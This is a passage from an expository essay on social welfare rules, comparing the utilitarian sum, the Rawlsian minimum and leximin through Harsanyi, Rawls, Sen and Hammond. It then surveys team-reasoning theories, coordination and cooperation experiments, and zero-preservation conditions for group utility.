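Many welfare economists accepted Sen's criticism, especially after John Weymark surveyed the debate in 1991. Mongin and Pivato think that some of them took it too far. The criticism shows only that these utilities might not measure welfare, and further axioms can tie the two together. One candidate axiom is that a lottery is better for a person exactly when it has higher expected well-being. An even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it would then be just as good as keeping what one has, which seems too reckless.

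The theorem still limits what an opponent of the sum can say. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasise that it links a group's attitude to inequality with the attitude each member should take to risk. If equality matters because gains are worth more at low levels of well-being, each person should be cautious to the same degree when gambling with their own well-being. This permits a strong priority for the worse off, but not the absolute priority that the minimum gives them. However strong that priority is, small gains to enough people will outweigh any loss to one.

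Harsanyi also assumes all the members use the same probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90 per cent and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent. Each can have a utility of 1 for certain, or they can bet, with Ann getting 2 and Bob 0 if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry. Both expect 1.8 from the bet, so both prefer it. The sum is 2 whether they bet or not, so a group that maximises the expected sum is indifferent, whatever probability it assigns to rain. Mongin and Pivato present a general result of this kind: if two members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and agree about at least one pair of options, a group cannot both maximise expected utility and respect every preference they share.

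### The coin toss

Suppose Ann and Bob both want a single ticket, which is worth a utility of 1 to whoever gets it. The outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the minimum is 0 in both. If they toss a fair coin for the ticket, each has an expected utility of 1/2, so the minimum of their expected utilities is 1/2, while the expected value of the minimum is still 0.

They could work out each person's expected utility before the toss and take the lower one. Economists call this the *ex ante* approach. Each person expects 1/2, so the toss is worth 1/2. But a group that maximises expected utility would have to value the toss at 0, because both outcomes are worth 0. The *ex ante* approach therefore violates independence, because mixing two equally good outcomes has produced something better than either.

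Or they could find the minimum for each outcome of the toss and then take the expected value, which is the *ex post* approach. The toss is then worth 0. The group maximises expected utility, but it goes against its members' preferences when each of them could instead have 0.4 for certain. The group would choose the certain option, because its minimum is 0.4. Ann and Bob would both rather toss, because they each expect 0.5 from it.

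Someone who defends the minimum must therefore reject either expected utility for groups or the Pareto condition for lotteries. Someone who defends the sum doesn't face this choice, because the sum is 1 for both outcomes and its expected value for the toss is also 1.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi that tossing a coin for the ticket is better than handing it to Ann, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. A group can find (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good and still prefer a coin toss to either. On this view, independence may be a reasonable condition for an individual but not for a group, which can also care about how it reaches an outcome.

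Public policy gives Diamond some support. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, lists American policies that treat people equally before a random draw but not after it, including random selection for jury service, random tax audits, the Green Card lottery and the draft lottery during the Vietnam War. People accept such policies, although Manski notes that democratic societies usually want equal treatment in the outcome too.

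A defender of the sum can reply that losing a fair toss is less bad for Bob than being passed over. The outcome "Ann gets the ticket" then gives Bob different utilities depending on how she got it, and the expected sum can favour the toss without violating independence. The drawback is that outcomes must now include how they came about. Diamond's view also has a difficulty, because once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the group again faces a choice between (1, 0) and a new toss. If it always prefers a toss, it will never hand over the ticket, so it must remember that Bob has already had his chance.

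Diamond's objection weakens the argument for the sum more than it supports the minimum. The *ex ante* minimum favours the toss, but so do many other rules that favour a more even spread of chances, and the *ex post* minimum doesn't.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Another of Harsanyi's arguments for adding up utilities starts from impartiality. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a rich man who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor official. This is only a personal preference; to make a moral judgement, he should choose as if he had an equal chance of ending up in each person's position. He must also imagine having each person's tastes, because a diet rich in fish is good for people who like fish, whether or not he does.

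If there are $n$ people and he maximises expected utility, he values each social system at

$$\frac1n u_1+\frac1n u_2+\dots+\frac1n u_n,$$

which is the average. The derivation is very short, but it inherits Sen's problem. If the chooser is cautious about well-being, the utilities he averages will not be proportional to well-being, and the result will be prioritarian.

Rawls also asks what people would choose if they did not know who they were. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971), the parties to a social contract must agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or aims in life. Rawls grants that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties used any, but he thinks they should not base such an important choice on probabilities for which they have no evidence. He argues that they should compare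 the worst position in each society and choose the society where that position is best.

However, refusing to use probabilities doesn't by itself lead to the minimum. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard rules for choosing when probabilities are unavailable. Laplace's rule treats all possibilities as equally likely. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Savage's rule minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what one gets and the most one could have got in the same position. Hurwicz's rule uses a weighted average of the best and worst cases.

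| | Give | Share | Keep | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace: average | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Give |
| Maximin: worst case | 0 | 3 | 0 | Share |
| Savage: largest regret | 5 | 6 | 10 | Give |
| Hurwicz: weight 0.8 on the worst case | 2 | 3.2 | 1 | Share |

For example, if you share and turn out to be $j$, you get 4 when you could have had 10, so your regret is 6. Hurwicz's rule recommends sharing only if the weight on the worst case is above 2/3. Ignorance therefore supports maximin only when combined with a reason for extreme caution.

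Rawls offers such a reason. He argues that, besides having no basis for probabilities, the parties care little about gains above the minimum that his principles would secure, and that other principles could leave them in a position they could hardly accept. This may be plausible if the parties are choosing between levels of income, but it is much less plausible if they are choosing between utilities, which already measure how much people care. Someone who cared little about the difference between sharing and giving could not have a utility of 4 in one case and 10 in the other.

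Harsanyi thinks maximin is irrational even for a single person's choices, since anyone who followed it could never cross a street. Suppose you have a dull, badly paid job in New York and someone offers you an excellent one in Chicago, which you can take only if you fly there. The worst outcome of accepting is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you must stay in New York, however small the risk and however good the job.

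He also argues that nobody can really avoid using probabilities. Suppose you must choose between a bet that pays 100 dollars if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays 100 dollars if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if the outcome you bet on had a probability of at least 1/2. Similarly, a person who chooses a society by its worst position acts as if they were almost certain to end up there. Harsanyi sees no justification for such a high probability.

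This reply is strongest against maximin as a general rule for uncertain choices. But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls that rule and maximin as a standard of fairness "two very different things", and gives reasons for the fairness standard that do not rely on the general rule. One can think that a group should put its worst-off members first without thinking that people should never fly because the plane might crash.

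Rawls later relied more on reciprocity. When the better-off accept an arrangement designed to benefit the worst-off, they show that they do not want to gain at the expense of people who have less. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that this argument depends on considering unequal divisions in an order that Rawls cannot justify. Many departures from equality may benefit everyone, and reciprocity alone doesn't single out the one that is best for the worst-off. Otsuka argues that a natural repair leads to a principle of "restricted utility", which raises the average while guaranteeing everybody a minimum. He defends the priority of the worst-off on other grounds.

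### Harsanyi's counterexamples and Rawls's defence

In his 1975 paper, Harsanyi also tests maximin on cases without uncertainty. In one case, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months. Harsanyi takes maximin to favour the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, whereas the sum favours the otherwise healthy one.

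The example depends on what utility measures. Suppose it measures further years of life, and the drug would give the healthy patient 40 years and the cancer patient half a year. The patient who doesn't get the drug dies, so the minimum is 0 either way, and leximin breaks the tie by giving the drug to the healthy patient. The example counts against maximin only if the cancer patient is worse off no matter who gets the drug, for instance because utility covers each patient's whole life.

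Harsanyi's other main example doesn't have this problem. A society of two people has leftover resources that it cannot divide. It can teach advanced mathematics to one person, who has exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or train the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces. If the utilities are 90 and 20 with the mathematics lessons and 50 and 21 with the training, maximin recommends the training, although the first person loses 40 and the second gains 1. Harsanyi adds that maximin would still favor the worst-off person however many people had to give up their education to improve that person's condition slightly.

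Rawls knew that his view had such implications and defended them with Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. He argued that if society passes someone over because others would benefit more, it treats that person as a means to the others' benefit. Harsanyi replied that using a person as a means involves using their body or abilities, or perhaps their property, and that denying them resources they never owned uses none of these. He added that if it is wrong to neglect one person's small need for the sake of another's large one, it must be even worse to neglect the large need for the sake of the small one.

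In 1974 Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". He meant it to apply to the basic institutions of a society, not to how doctors treat patients or universities treat students. Harsanyi considered this a very weak defence, because the examples can easily be made larger. A country must also decide whether to spend its medical budget on the patients who would benefit most or on those who are most ill, and its decision may affect hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi asked how many people it would take for different moral principles to apply, and why.

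But enlarging Harsanyi's examples to include more people doesn't fully answer Rawls, whose restriction is about more than the number of people. His version of maximin, the difference principle, compares people's shares of "primary goods" such as income, wealth and opportunities, and it applies only after a society has secured equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. As Shenoy and Martin explain, it compares representative members of economic classes, not particular individuals. Harsanyi's examples depend on how much people benefit from a drug or a mathematics lesson, which a list of primary goods does not include.

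The restriction doesn't help someone who uses the minimum of individual utilities as a general measure of how well a group is doing. That rule applies to groups of any size, including two players in a game, and Harsanyi's mathematics example counts directly against it. The rule is called the "Rawlsian minimum" because its form comes from Rawls, but he did not propose it for this purpose.

Both maximin and the sum can give implausible answers about how much to save for future generations. If technological progress will make later generations richer anyway, maximin recommends that the present generation save nothing, since saving moves resources from poorer people to richer ones. Rawls avoids this conclusion by assuming that the parties behind the veil care about their descendants, which Harsanyi criticises as an *ad hoc* addition. Frank Ramsey showed in 1928 that the sum can require people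 to save more than half of the national income, even with utility functions that look reasonable. Harsanyi agrees that this is unacceptable. He argues that Ramsey's functions exaggerate how much future people would gain, partly because investments can become useless, as when canals lost most of their value to the railways.

### Conditions that single out leximin or the sum

One can also compare the rules without lotteries or a veil of ignorance, by asking which conditions a ranking of utility profiles should meet. Defenders of the sum and of leximin can both accept anonymity and strong Pareto. Anonymity means that the ranking doesn't depend on who has which utility, so (1, 5) is as good as (5, 1). Strong Pareto means that a profile is better if it gives someone more and nobody less. The plain minimum fails strong Pareto, which is one reason the debate is usually about leximin.

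Peter Hammond added a condition for conflicts between two people. Suppose one of them is worse off than the other in both of two profiles, and nobody else's utility changes. The profile that is better for the worse-off person then counts as better for the group, regardless of the size of the gain and loss. For example, (2, 3) is better than (1, 100). As Bosmans and Ooghe report, Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies this condition, anonymity and strong Pareto.

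For two people, the proof starts by using anonymity to list the lower utility first in each profile. Suppose one profile has a higher first number than the other. It is better by strong Pareto if its second number is at least as high, and by Hammond's condition if its second number is lower. If the first numbers are equal, strong Pareto favours the profile with the higher second number, so the ranking is the same as leximin's.

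Hammond's condition compares two people at a time, but it also affects choices in larger groups. Start from (1, 100, 100). By the condition, raising the first person to 2 and lowering the second to 5 is an improvement, which gives (2, 5, 100). Raising the first person to 3 and lowering the third to 5 is another, which gives (3, 5, 5). Strong Pareto ranks (4, 6, 6) higher still. By transitivity, (4, 6, 6) is better than (1, 100, 100), although one person gains 3 and two people lose 94 each. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves more generally that, under standard conditions, a group that settles all two-person conflicts equitably, in one of several senses, must make all its choices equitably in the same sense. Under these conditions, anyone who gives priority to the worse-off of two people must also give priority to one worse-off person over a million better-off people.

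Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers singled out the sum by keeping anonymity and strong Pareto and replacing Hammond's condition with the requirement that adding a constant to one person's utility in every profile leaves the ranking unchanged, even if each person has a different constant. The ranking then depends only on how much each person gains or loses, not on how well off anyone is to begin with.

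This leads to the sum. Subtracting 5 from the second person's utility in both (0, 10) and (5, 5) gives (0, 5) and (5, 0). These are equally good by anonymity, so the original profiles are equally good too. The same argument works for any two profiles with the same sum in a group of two, and repeating it extends the result to larger groups. If the sums differ, the profile with the higher sum is better by strong Pareto.

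A defender of the sum must therefore reject Hammond's condition, and a defender of leximin must reject the condition about constants. Leximin ranks (5, 5) above (0, 10), but if we subtract 5 from the second person's utility in both, it ranks the results, (5, 0) and (0, 5), equally. Neither rejection is absurd, because Hammond's condition lets a tiny gain outweigh a huge loss, as in Harsanyi's examples, and the condition about constants makes it irrelevant who is worse off.

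Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, shows how ignoring welfare levels can disadvantage someone with a disability. He considers dividing a fixed income between people whose welfare rises with income, but more and more slowly. Suppose one person's welfare is $\sqrt y$ at income $y$ and another's is only $\tfrac12\sqrt y$, because of a disability. If they share 10 units of income, the sum is highest when the disabled person gets 2 and the other gets 8. The disabled person, who would be worse off even with an equal income, gets less because he gains less welfare from it. Maximin reverses the shares and leaves both with a welfare of about 1.4. Sen's "weak equity axiom" says that someone who is worse off than another person at every equal income should not get less income, which rules out the division that maximises the sum.

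Sen also has an axiom that counts against maximin and leximin. Suppose three people who benefit equally from income have 10, 11 and 100. Taking 30 from the richest and 1 from the poorest, and giving both amounts to the person in the middle, leaves the three with 9, 42 and 70. Under maximin and leximin, this change is worse, as is any change that makes the poorest person poorer. Sen's axiom requires only that *some* such pair of transfers be an improvement, if the amount taken from the rich is large enough compared with the amount taken from the poor.

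A rule can satisfy both axioms, as does one of Sen's examples, which minimises the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. With a fixed total income, this amounts to giving the lowest income the heaviest weight, the next lowest a lighter one, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the incomes 10, 11 and 100 score 152 and the incomes 9, 42 and 70 score 181. But Sen does not propose this rule as the answer, because it depends only on incomes and would divide them equally whatever people's needs. He thinks a better theory would take account of both how well off people are and how much they stand to gain or lose.

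## What do people aim at when they decide as a group?

The arguments for the sum and the minimum concern what a group should maximise. Theories of team reasoning, in which each member does her part in the best profile for the group, also try to predict what people do, so they need some account of "best". The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, the main developers of the theory, disagreed about what "best" means, and neither committed himself to the minimum, the sum or the average.

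### When the team's interest costs a member

Bacharach expected a team to prefer one profile to another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. He also expected teams to care about fairness. Gold (2014) explains in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that Bacharach offered both ideas as hypotheses for experiments to test, not as part of what it means to be a team. Bacharach used the average as an example in 1999, and several later papers did the same, but his theory works with other objectives too.

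The Pareto condition leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation is better for the team than mutual defection, but the Pareto condition doesn't determine whether one-sided cooperation is better or worse than mutual defection.

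This matters when members can't rely on one another. Bacharach supposes that each player thinks in terms of "we" with probability $\omega$, and otherwise reasons individually and defects. Those who think in terms of "we" choose the plan with the highest expected group utility, allowing for the chance that the other player won't take part. Write $u_C$, $u_F$ and $u_D$ for the group's utility when both cooperate, when only one does and when neither does. A plan for both to cooperate is then worth

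$$\omega^2u_C+2\omega(1-\omega)u_F+(1-\omega)^2u_D.$$

Under the sum, the group's utility is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for one-sided cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. Because one-sided cooperation is better for the group than mutual defection, Gold and Colman point out that a team reasoner should cooperate even if she is certain that the other player will defect and leave her with 0. Under the minimum, the utilities are 3, 0 and 1, and the plan beats mutual defection only if $\omega$ is above 1/2. Both rules rank mutual cooperation highest, but they differ on what a player who doubts her partner should do.

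Bacharach accepted that team reasoning could leave a member worse off. He thought identifying with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause.

### Sugden and mutual advantage

Sugden changed his mind about what teams aim at. In 2000 he thought that a group's objective need not be built from its members' preferences, and could even be "contrary to the unanimous preferences of those members", in a passage that Gold and Colman quote. For example, a football team might keep trying to score although every player would rather go home. No rule that respects the Pareto condition could represent such a team's objective.

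Sugden later came to see team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, which rules out sacrificing a member for the good of the rest. Karpus and Gold report his two conditions from 2015 for a profile to be mutually beneficial. Each player must get more than her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do, and each player's participation must be necessary for the result. "Maximin" here refers to a single player's possible payoffs, not to the worst-off member of a group. Sugden's players also want assurance that the others will do their part, so they don't cooperate with someone who may well defect.

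In the game where agent $i$ can give, share or keep, $i$ can secure 5 by keeping and can't get more any other way, so no profile is mutually beneficial. Giving maximizes the sum and sharing maximizes the minimum, but a team that aims at mutual advantage has no reason to form. Sugden's baseline is whatever a player can secure alone, even if securing it leaves the other with nothing.

Sugden's criterion also doesn't rank the profiles that pass it. In Hi-Lo, a player who picks either action for certain can guarantee only 0, so both (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are mutually beneficial. Sugden accepts this because he thinks people can reasonably follow a convention that benefits everyone even if a better one is possible. But predicting Hi was the main attraction of team reasoning, so Gold and Colman leave this version of his theory out of their defence.

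### Measuring mutual advantage

Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, turn Sugden's idea into a formula that ranks profiles. They object to the sum and the average with an altered Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the row player gains more than the column player from defecting alone:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
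| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The sum is highest when only the row player defects, because 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2. The column player then gets 0, although she could have secured 1 by defecting. The minimum is highest under mutual cooperation, which is the only profile that gives both players more than they can secure alone.

This conflict between the sum and the minimum arises only because, as Karpus and Radzvilas assume, the players cannot share their payoffs afterwards.

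Their formula measures how far each player moves from a reference point $r_i$ towards the highest payoff $m_i$ that the player could get in the game:

$$\text{individual advantage of } i=\frac{u_i(a)-r_i}{m_i-r_i}.$$

The mutual advantage of a profile is the lowest individual advantage in it. A team should choose the profile with the highest mutual advantage, as long as every player gets at least her maximin payoff.

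In their examples, the reference point is the worst payoff a player could get if everyone reasoned individually. In the altered game, individual reasoning leads only to mutual defection, so the reference point is 1 for both players.

| Profile | Row's advantage | Column's advantage | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only row defects | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
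| Only column defects | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual cooperation is best, as it is under the minimum. Karpus and Radzvilas give the same answer when players may randomise, but here their formula ranks another outcome higher. If the column player cooperates and the row player defects one time in seven, the row player's expected payoff is about 2.4 and the column player's is about 1.7, and each has an advantage of about 0.36. The column player loses out because the row player's best payoff is further away, so the same gain in payoff gives the row player a smaller advantage. This change would be worse under the plain minimum, because it lowers the worse-off player's payoff from 2 to about 1.7.

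The formula avoids comparing raw payoffs. Tripling all of one player's payoffs triples both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and adding a constant to them changes neither, so the team's choice stays the same. Such changes can alter the choice under the simpler rules, the minimum and the sum. If we add 10 to all the row player's payoffs, the column player has the lower payoff in every profile, and the minimum is highest when only she defects. If the row player's payoff for defecting alone is 3 instead of 5, the sum is highest when both cooperate, but after tripling his payoffs it is highest when only he defects.

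Karpus and Radzvilas admit that their formula still compares players in one respect, because it treats a quarter of the way to one player's best outcome as equal to a quarter of the way to another's. They argue that players can make this comparison without knowing how much well-being anyone gets. But the formula doesn't account for how much each player has at stake, so it would treat someone who might lose a house the same as someone who might lose a coin. If the players' stakes can be compared, they recommend rescaling the advantages to reflect the differences.

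The choice of reference point can change which outcome the formula selects. In another of their games, the possible payoffs are (9, 10), (10, 1), (9, 0) and (0, 0), and the row player can secure 9 alone. With a reference point of 0 for both players, (9, 10) has a mutual advantage of 0.9 and is clearly the best. But if we measure advantage from what each player can secure alone, as Sugden's approach suggests, the row player's reference point becomes 9, and (9, 10) gives him no advantage. The formula, which was designed to prevent sacrifice, then selects (10, 1), where the row player gains 1 and the column player loses 9 compared with (9, 10).

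If a member doesn't care about the outcome, her best payoff equals her reference point, so her individual advantage is undefined. Karpus and Radzvilas conclude that no outcome can then be mutually advantageous for the group, however much the others could gain by working together.

### Can individual reasoning do the same job?

All these theories assume that people reason as a team. In Hi-Lo, players don't need to do this if each values a profile by the best group result that her own action makes possible. If (Hi, Hi) is worth 5 to the group and (Lo, Lo) is worth 1, then playing Hi is worth 5 to her and playing Lo is worth 1, whatever her partner does, so she can choose Hi by ordinary individual reasoning. Two more familiar changes, making the players more altruistic and replacing their payoffs with the group's utility, don't remove the need for team reasoning.

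The same change works in any game with a single best profile for the group. The group can reach that profile only if each player does her part, so doing her part is always better for her than any other action.

She may also care about her own payoff, with a weight of $\gamma$, alongside a weight of $\delta$ on the best group result that her action makes possible. If her partner plays Lo, Hi is worth $5\delta$ to her and Lo is worth $\gamma+\delta$. She will choose Hi if $4\delta>\gamma$, and (Lo, Lo) is then no longer an equilibrium.

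Such a player cares about more than outcomes. If she plays Hi and her partner plays Lo, both get nothing, just as they would if the actions were reversed. But she prefers the first case because she has done her part.

It is debatable whether this reduces team reasoning to individual reasoning, because her payoffs depend on the group's utility, and she may have to think as a member of the group to work out that utility. The two theories predict the same choices when $\gamma=0$, so experiments that record only choices cannot distinguish a team reasoner from an individual who wants to do her part. They can still provide evidence about the group's utility.

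### Experiments on coordination

Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) tested team reasoning in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Karpus and Gold describe one of the games, in which two players each choose one of four options. They get 10 each if they match on any of the first three, 9 each if they match on the fourth, and nothing if they don't match. The players can tell the options apart only by their payoffs.

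The main rival to team reasoning was cognitive hierarchy theory. It says that some players choose at random, some choose the best reply to a random choice, and some choose the best reply to players of that second kind. Against a random partner, each of the first three options has an expected payoff of 2.5 and the fourth has 2.25, so anyone who reasons this way avoids the fourth. But two team reasoners who aim for 10 will match only one time in three, for an expected payoff of 3.33. They do better if both choose the fourth option, which gives them 9 for certain.

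The results in Amsterdam favoured team reasoning and those in Nottingham favoured cognitive hierarchy theory. The researchers suspected that the participants' other tasks had influenced their choices. In Amsterdam, those tasks involved picking the odd one out, which may have drawn attention to the fourth option. In Nottingham, they gave people more scope to pick favourites. The players in this game always get equal payoffs, so the minimum, the sum and the average rank the outcomes in the same way.

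Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Robert Sugden (2013) ran a similar experiment with some unequal payoffs. Two players each chose one of three slices of a pie and were paid only if they chose the same slice. In all eleven games, two of the slices were either identical or mirror images of each other, which made the third easier to coordinate on. Karpus and Gold report the results, and three of the games are especially useful for comparing the sum with the minimum:

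| Payoffs for the two similar slices | Payoffs for the third slice | Players choosing the third slice |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 11) and (11, 9) | (10, 10) | 86% |
| (9, 12) and (12, 9) | (10, 11) | 73% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (11, 9) | 30% |

In each game, all three slices have the same sum. Players who cared only about the sum and about matching should therefore have chosen the third slice every time. Most did so when it had the highest minimum, but not when it had the lowest.

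This is some evidence against the sum, but it doesn't show that people wanted to help the worse-off player. When two people divide a fixed total, raising the lower payoff also reduces the gap, so a preference for equality would have the same effect. Self-interest may also have affected the third game, where one player could get 11 from the third slice and the other only 9.

Faillo and colleagues had assumed that team reasoners would consider the chance of matching and choose the third slice in every game. It was the most popular choice in seven of the eleven games. But when the two similar slices each paid (10, 10) and the third paid (9, 9), only 18 per cent chose the third, although players who chose one of the other two had to guess which one to aim for.

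Karpus and Gold suggest that players first look for the slices with the highest mutual advantage and consider how to coordinate only if several are tied. This accounts for the main pattern in ten of the eleven games, but it also predicts that nobody will choose (11, 9) over (10, 10), and 30 per cent did. Choosing the highest minimum and then breaking ties in favour of the distinctive slice gives the same predictions in all eleven games, so the experiment can't distinguish mutual advantage from the plain minimum.

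### Cooperation against one's own interest

In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) studied games where, unlike in the coordination games, a player gains by departing from a plan that the other player follows. Their 81 participants, mostly students, played for real money.

In the first experiment, each participant chose one of five ways to assign money to themselves and an unidentified partner. Each was then paid the amount they had assigned to themselves plus the amount their partner had assigned to them. Two of the stories were about raising money for a cause and two were about gambling, but the participants always kept the money. The table gives the amounts in pounds, with the chooser's own amount first.

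| Story | Best for the pair | Best for oneself | Chose best for the pair | Chose best for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity collection | 5, 6 | 6, 4 | 59% | 35% |
| Campaign against a test site for genetically modified crops | 4, 6 | 6, 3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | 5, 6 | 6, 2 | 23% | 54% |
| Poker | 4, 5 | 5, 2 | 22% | 59% |

The stories themselves, not just the payoffs, probably influenced whether people thought as a group, because people were more willing to cooperate where cooperating raised the pair's total less. Choosing what was best for the pair instead of oneself raised the total by 1 pound in each of the first two stories, compared with 3 pounds in the prize draw and 2 in poker.

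The second experiment used the same participants and five games without stories. Each game had three actions per player and one Nash equilibrium, and both players could do better than the equilibrium if they both chose a cooperative action. In the first game, mutual cooperation paid 8 pounds each and the equilibrium paid 6, but a player could get 9 by departing from mutual cooperation. Between 53 and 86 per cent of players chose the cooperative action, depending on the game. At least three quarters of these players expected their partner to cooperate too, so most were passing up an extra pound they could have expected to get.

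Some of the games are better evidence for team reasoning than others. The 86 per cent came from the only game in which the cooperative action was also the single best reply to a random partner, with an expected payoff of 7.33 against 6.67 for the next best. Many participants could have chosen it without thinking about the group. In the fifth game, cooperation had an expected payoff of only 6 against a random partner, compared with 7.67 for the equilibrium action, yet 54 per cent cooperated. This is harder to explain by individual reasoning, although the lead over the 46 per cent who chose the equilibrium action could be due to chance.

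We can't tell from these games which group utility the participants had in mind, because in all five, mutual cooperation has both the highest sum and the highest minimum, and gives the players equal payoffs. The same holds in the first experiment if both participants choose what is best for the pair.

A later experiment by Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) did include games where the rules lead to different outcomes. In one of them, the average is highest at (2, 5), while the minimum and mutual advantage are highest at (3, 3). But across the twelve games, participants spread their choices over several actions. Karpus and Gold think the games may have been so complicated that many people picked randomly or responded to a partner they expected to choose at random. So we can't tell from the results which objective participants preferred.

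### Judging a compromise from outside

Other experiments ask people to judge outcomes for a group they don't belong to. This makes it easier to compare the rules, because participants have no money at stake and don't have to guess what a partner will do. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) cites two earlier studies, by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, as evidence that people prefer maximising total utility to helping the worst-off. Its own experiments compare the sum with the Nash product, which multiplies the utilities.

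They asked American adults to advise a local health department. Each scenario had three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, for example by reducing the cost of a medical visit, and participants had to pick "the best compromise". One proposal might save each group 51 dollars per visit, while another might save two groups 101 dollars and the third group only 1 dollar. The second proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the first has a much larger Nash product.

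The main experiment had four versions, with 102 participants and 216 responses each for the scenarios where the two rules disagreed. In the version without charts, 116 responses matched the Nash product, 37 matched the sum, and the rest were for the remaining proposal. In each of the three versions with charts, 145 to 165 responses matched the Nash product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. One of the charts showed the sum as an area, so the charts did not all favour the product.

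The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. When the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, people without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, where random guessing would have given 44. People with charts chose it in 85 to 100 responses.

The results are clear evidence against the sum as a measure of a good compromise, but weaker evidence for the Nash product. All the benefits in the main experiment were 1, 51 or 101. With these numbers, the two rules can strictly disagree only if one proposal gives all three groups 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third 1. The Nash product then favours the equal proposal, which also has the highest minimum, so someone who cared only about the worst-off group, or only about equality, would have made the same choice.

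Moore and colleagues found the same preference for the product over the sum in a second set of scenarios, which used numbers from the whole range between 1 and 101. They also report that participants strongly preferred the product to the minimum when the two rules disagreed. This fits the view that people give weight to the worst-off without giving them absolute priority.

The word "compromise" may have encouraged participants to look for something every group could accept. People who want the best policy, or who must make the sacrifice themselves, might judge differently.

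Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did. When the rules agreed, it chose the recommended proposal more often than chance in only one of the four versions of the main set of scenarios, but in all four versions of the second set. The smaller models did worse. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would choose.

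## Which rules preserve a zero, and in which direction?

The minimum, the sum and the average differ in when they make a group's utility exactly zero, as well as in how they rank profiles. Tamminga and Duijf (2017), in *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, study groups whose members publicly agree on a plan, and one of their conditions concerns such zeros. They call a game zero-preserving if, for every action profile $a$ and all groups $F$ and $G$ with $F\subseteq G$,

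$$u_F(a)=0\;\Rightarrow\;u_G(a)=0.$$

The converse condition swaps the two sides:

$$u_G(a)=0\;\Rightarrow\;u_F(a)=0.$$

Here a zero for the group implies a zero for each of its subgroups, whereas zero-preservation runs from subgroup to group.

Zero-preservation and its converse are easy to confuse because "preserving a zero" could describe either. Zero-preservation can also be stated starting from the larger group: if $u_G(a)$ is not zero, then $u_F(a)$ is not zero either. This is the contrapositive, so it is equivalent to zero-preservation, not to the converse. A zero-preserving game can have a group at zero that contains a subgroup with nonzero utility. The converse rules this out, but it allows a subgroup at zero inside a group with nonzero utility.

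### The minimum, the sum and the average

The derivations below assume that no utility is negative.

Suppose first that group utility is the minimum and that $u_F(a)=0$. Then some member of $F$ has utility 0. That member also belongs to $G$, so the lowest utility in $G$ is at most 0, and it can't be below 0. Hence $u_G(a)=0$, and the game is zero-preserving whatever the members' utilities are.

If group utility is the sum and $u_G(a)=0$, then every member of $G$ has utility 0, because non-negative numbers add up to zero only if each of them is zero. Every subgroup then has utility 0 too, so the sum always satisfies the converse condition. So does the average, which is zero exactly when the sum is, although the two can rank groups of different sizes differently.

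Neither proof works in the other direction. In the game of giving, sharing and keeping, the profile is (0, 10) when $i$ gives. The sum is then 10 and the average is 5, although $i$ has 0, so the game is not zero-preserving under either rule. The same profile violates the converse condition under the minimum, because the pair has 0 and $j$ has 10.

Some games are still zero-preserving under the sum. Hi-Lo is one, because the players always get equal payoffs, so their sum is 0 only when both have 0. For the same reason, it satisfies the converse condition under the minimum. More generally, a game is zero-preserving under the sum exactly when, at every profile, either all agents have zero or none does. If $i$ has zero and $j$ doesn't at some profile, their sum is positive and the condition fails. If no such profile exists, a subgroup's sum is zero only when every agent has zero, and then every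 group's sum is zero too.

### Why no rule can satisfy both conditions

Suppose agent $i$ has utility 0 and agent $j$ has positive utility at some profile. If the game is zero-preserving, the pair's utility is 0 because $i$'s is. If the converse also holds, $j$'s utility must also be 0, which contradicts the assumption that it is positive.

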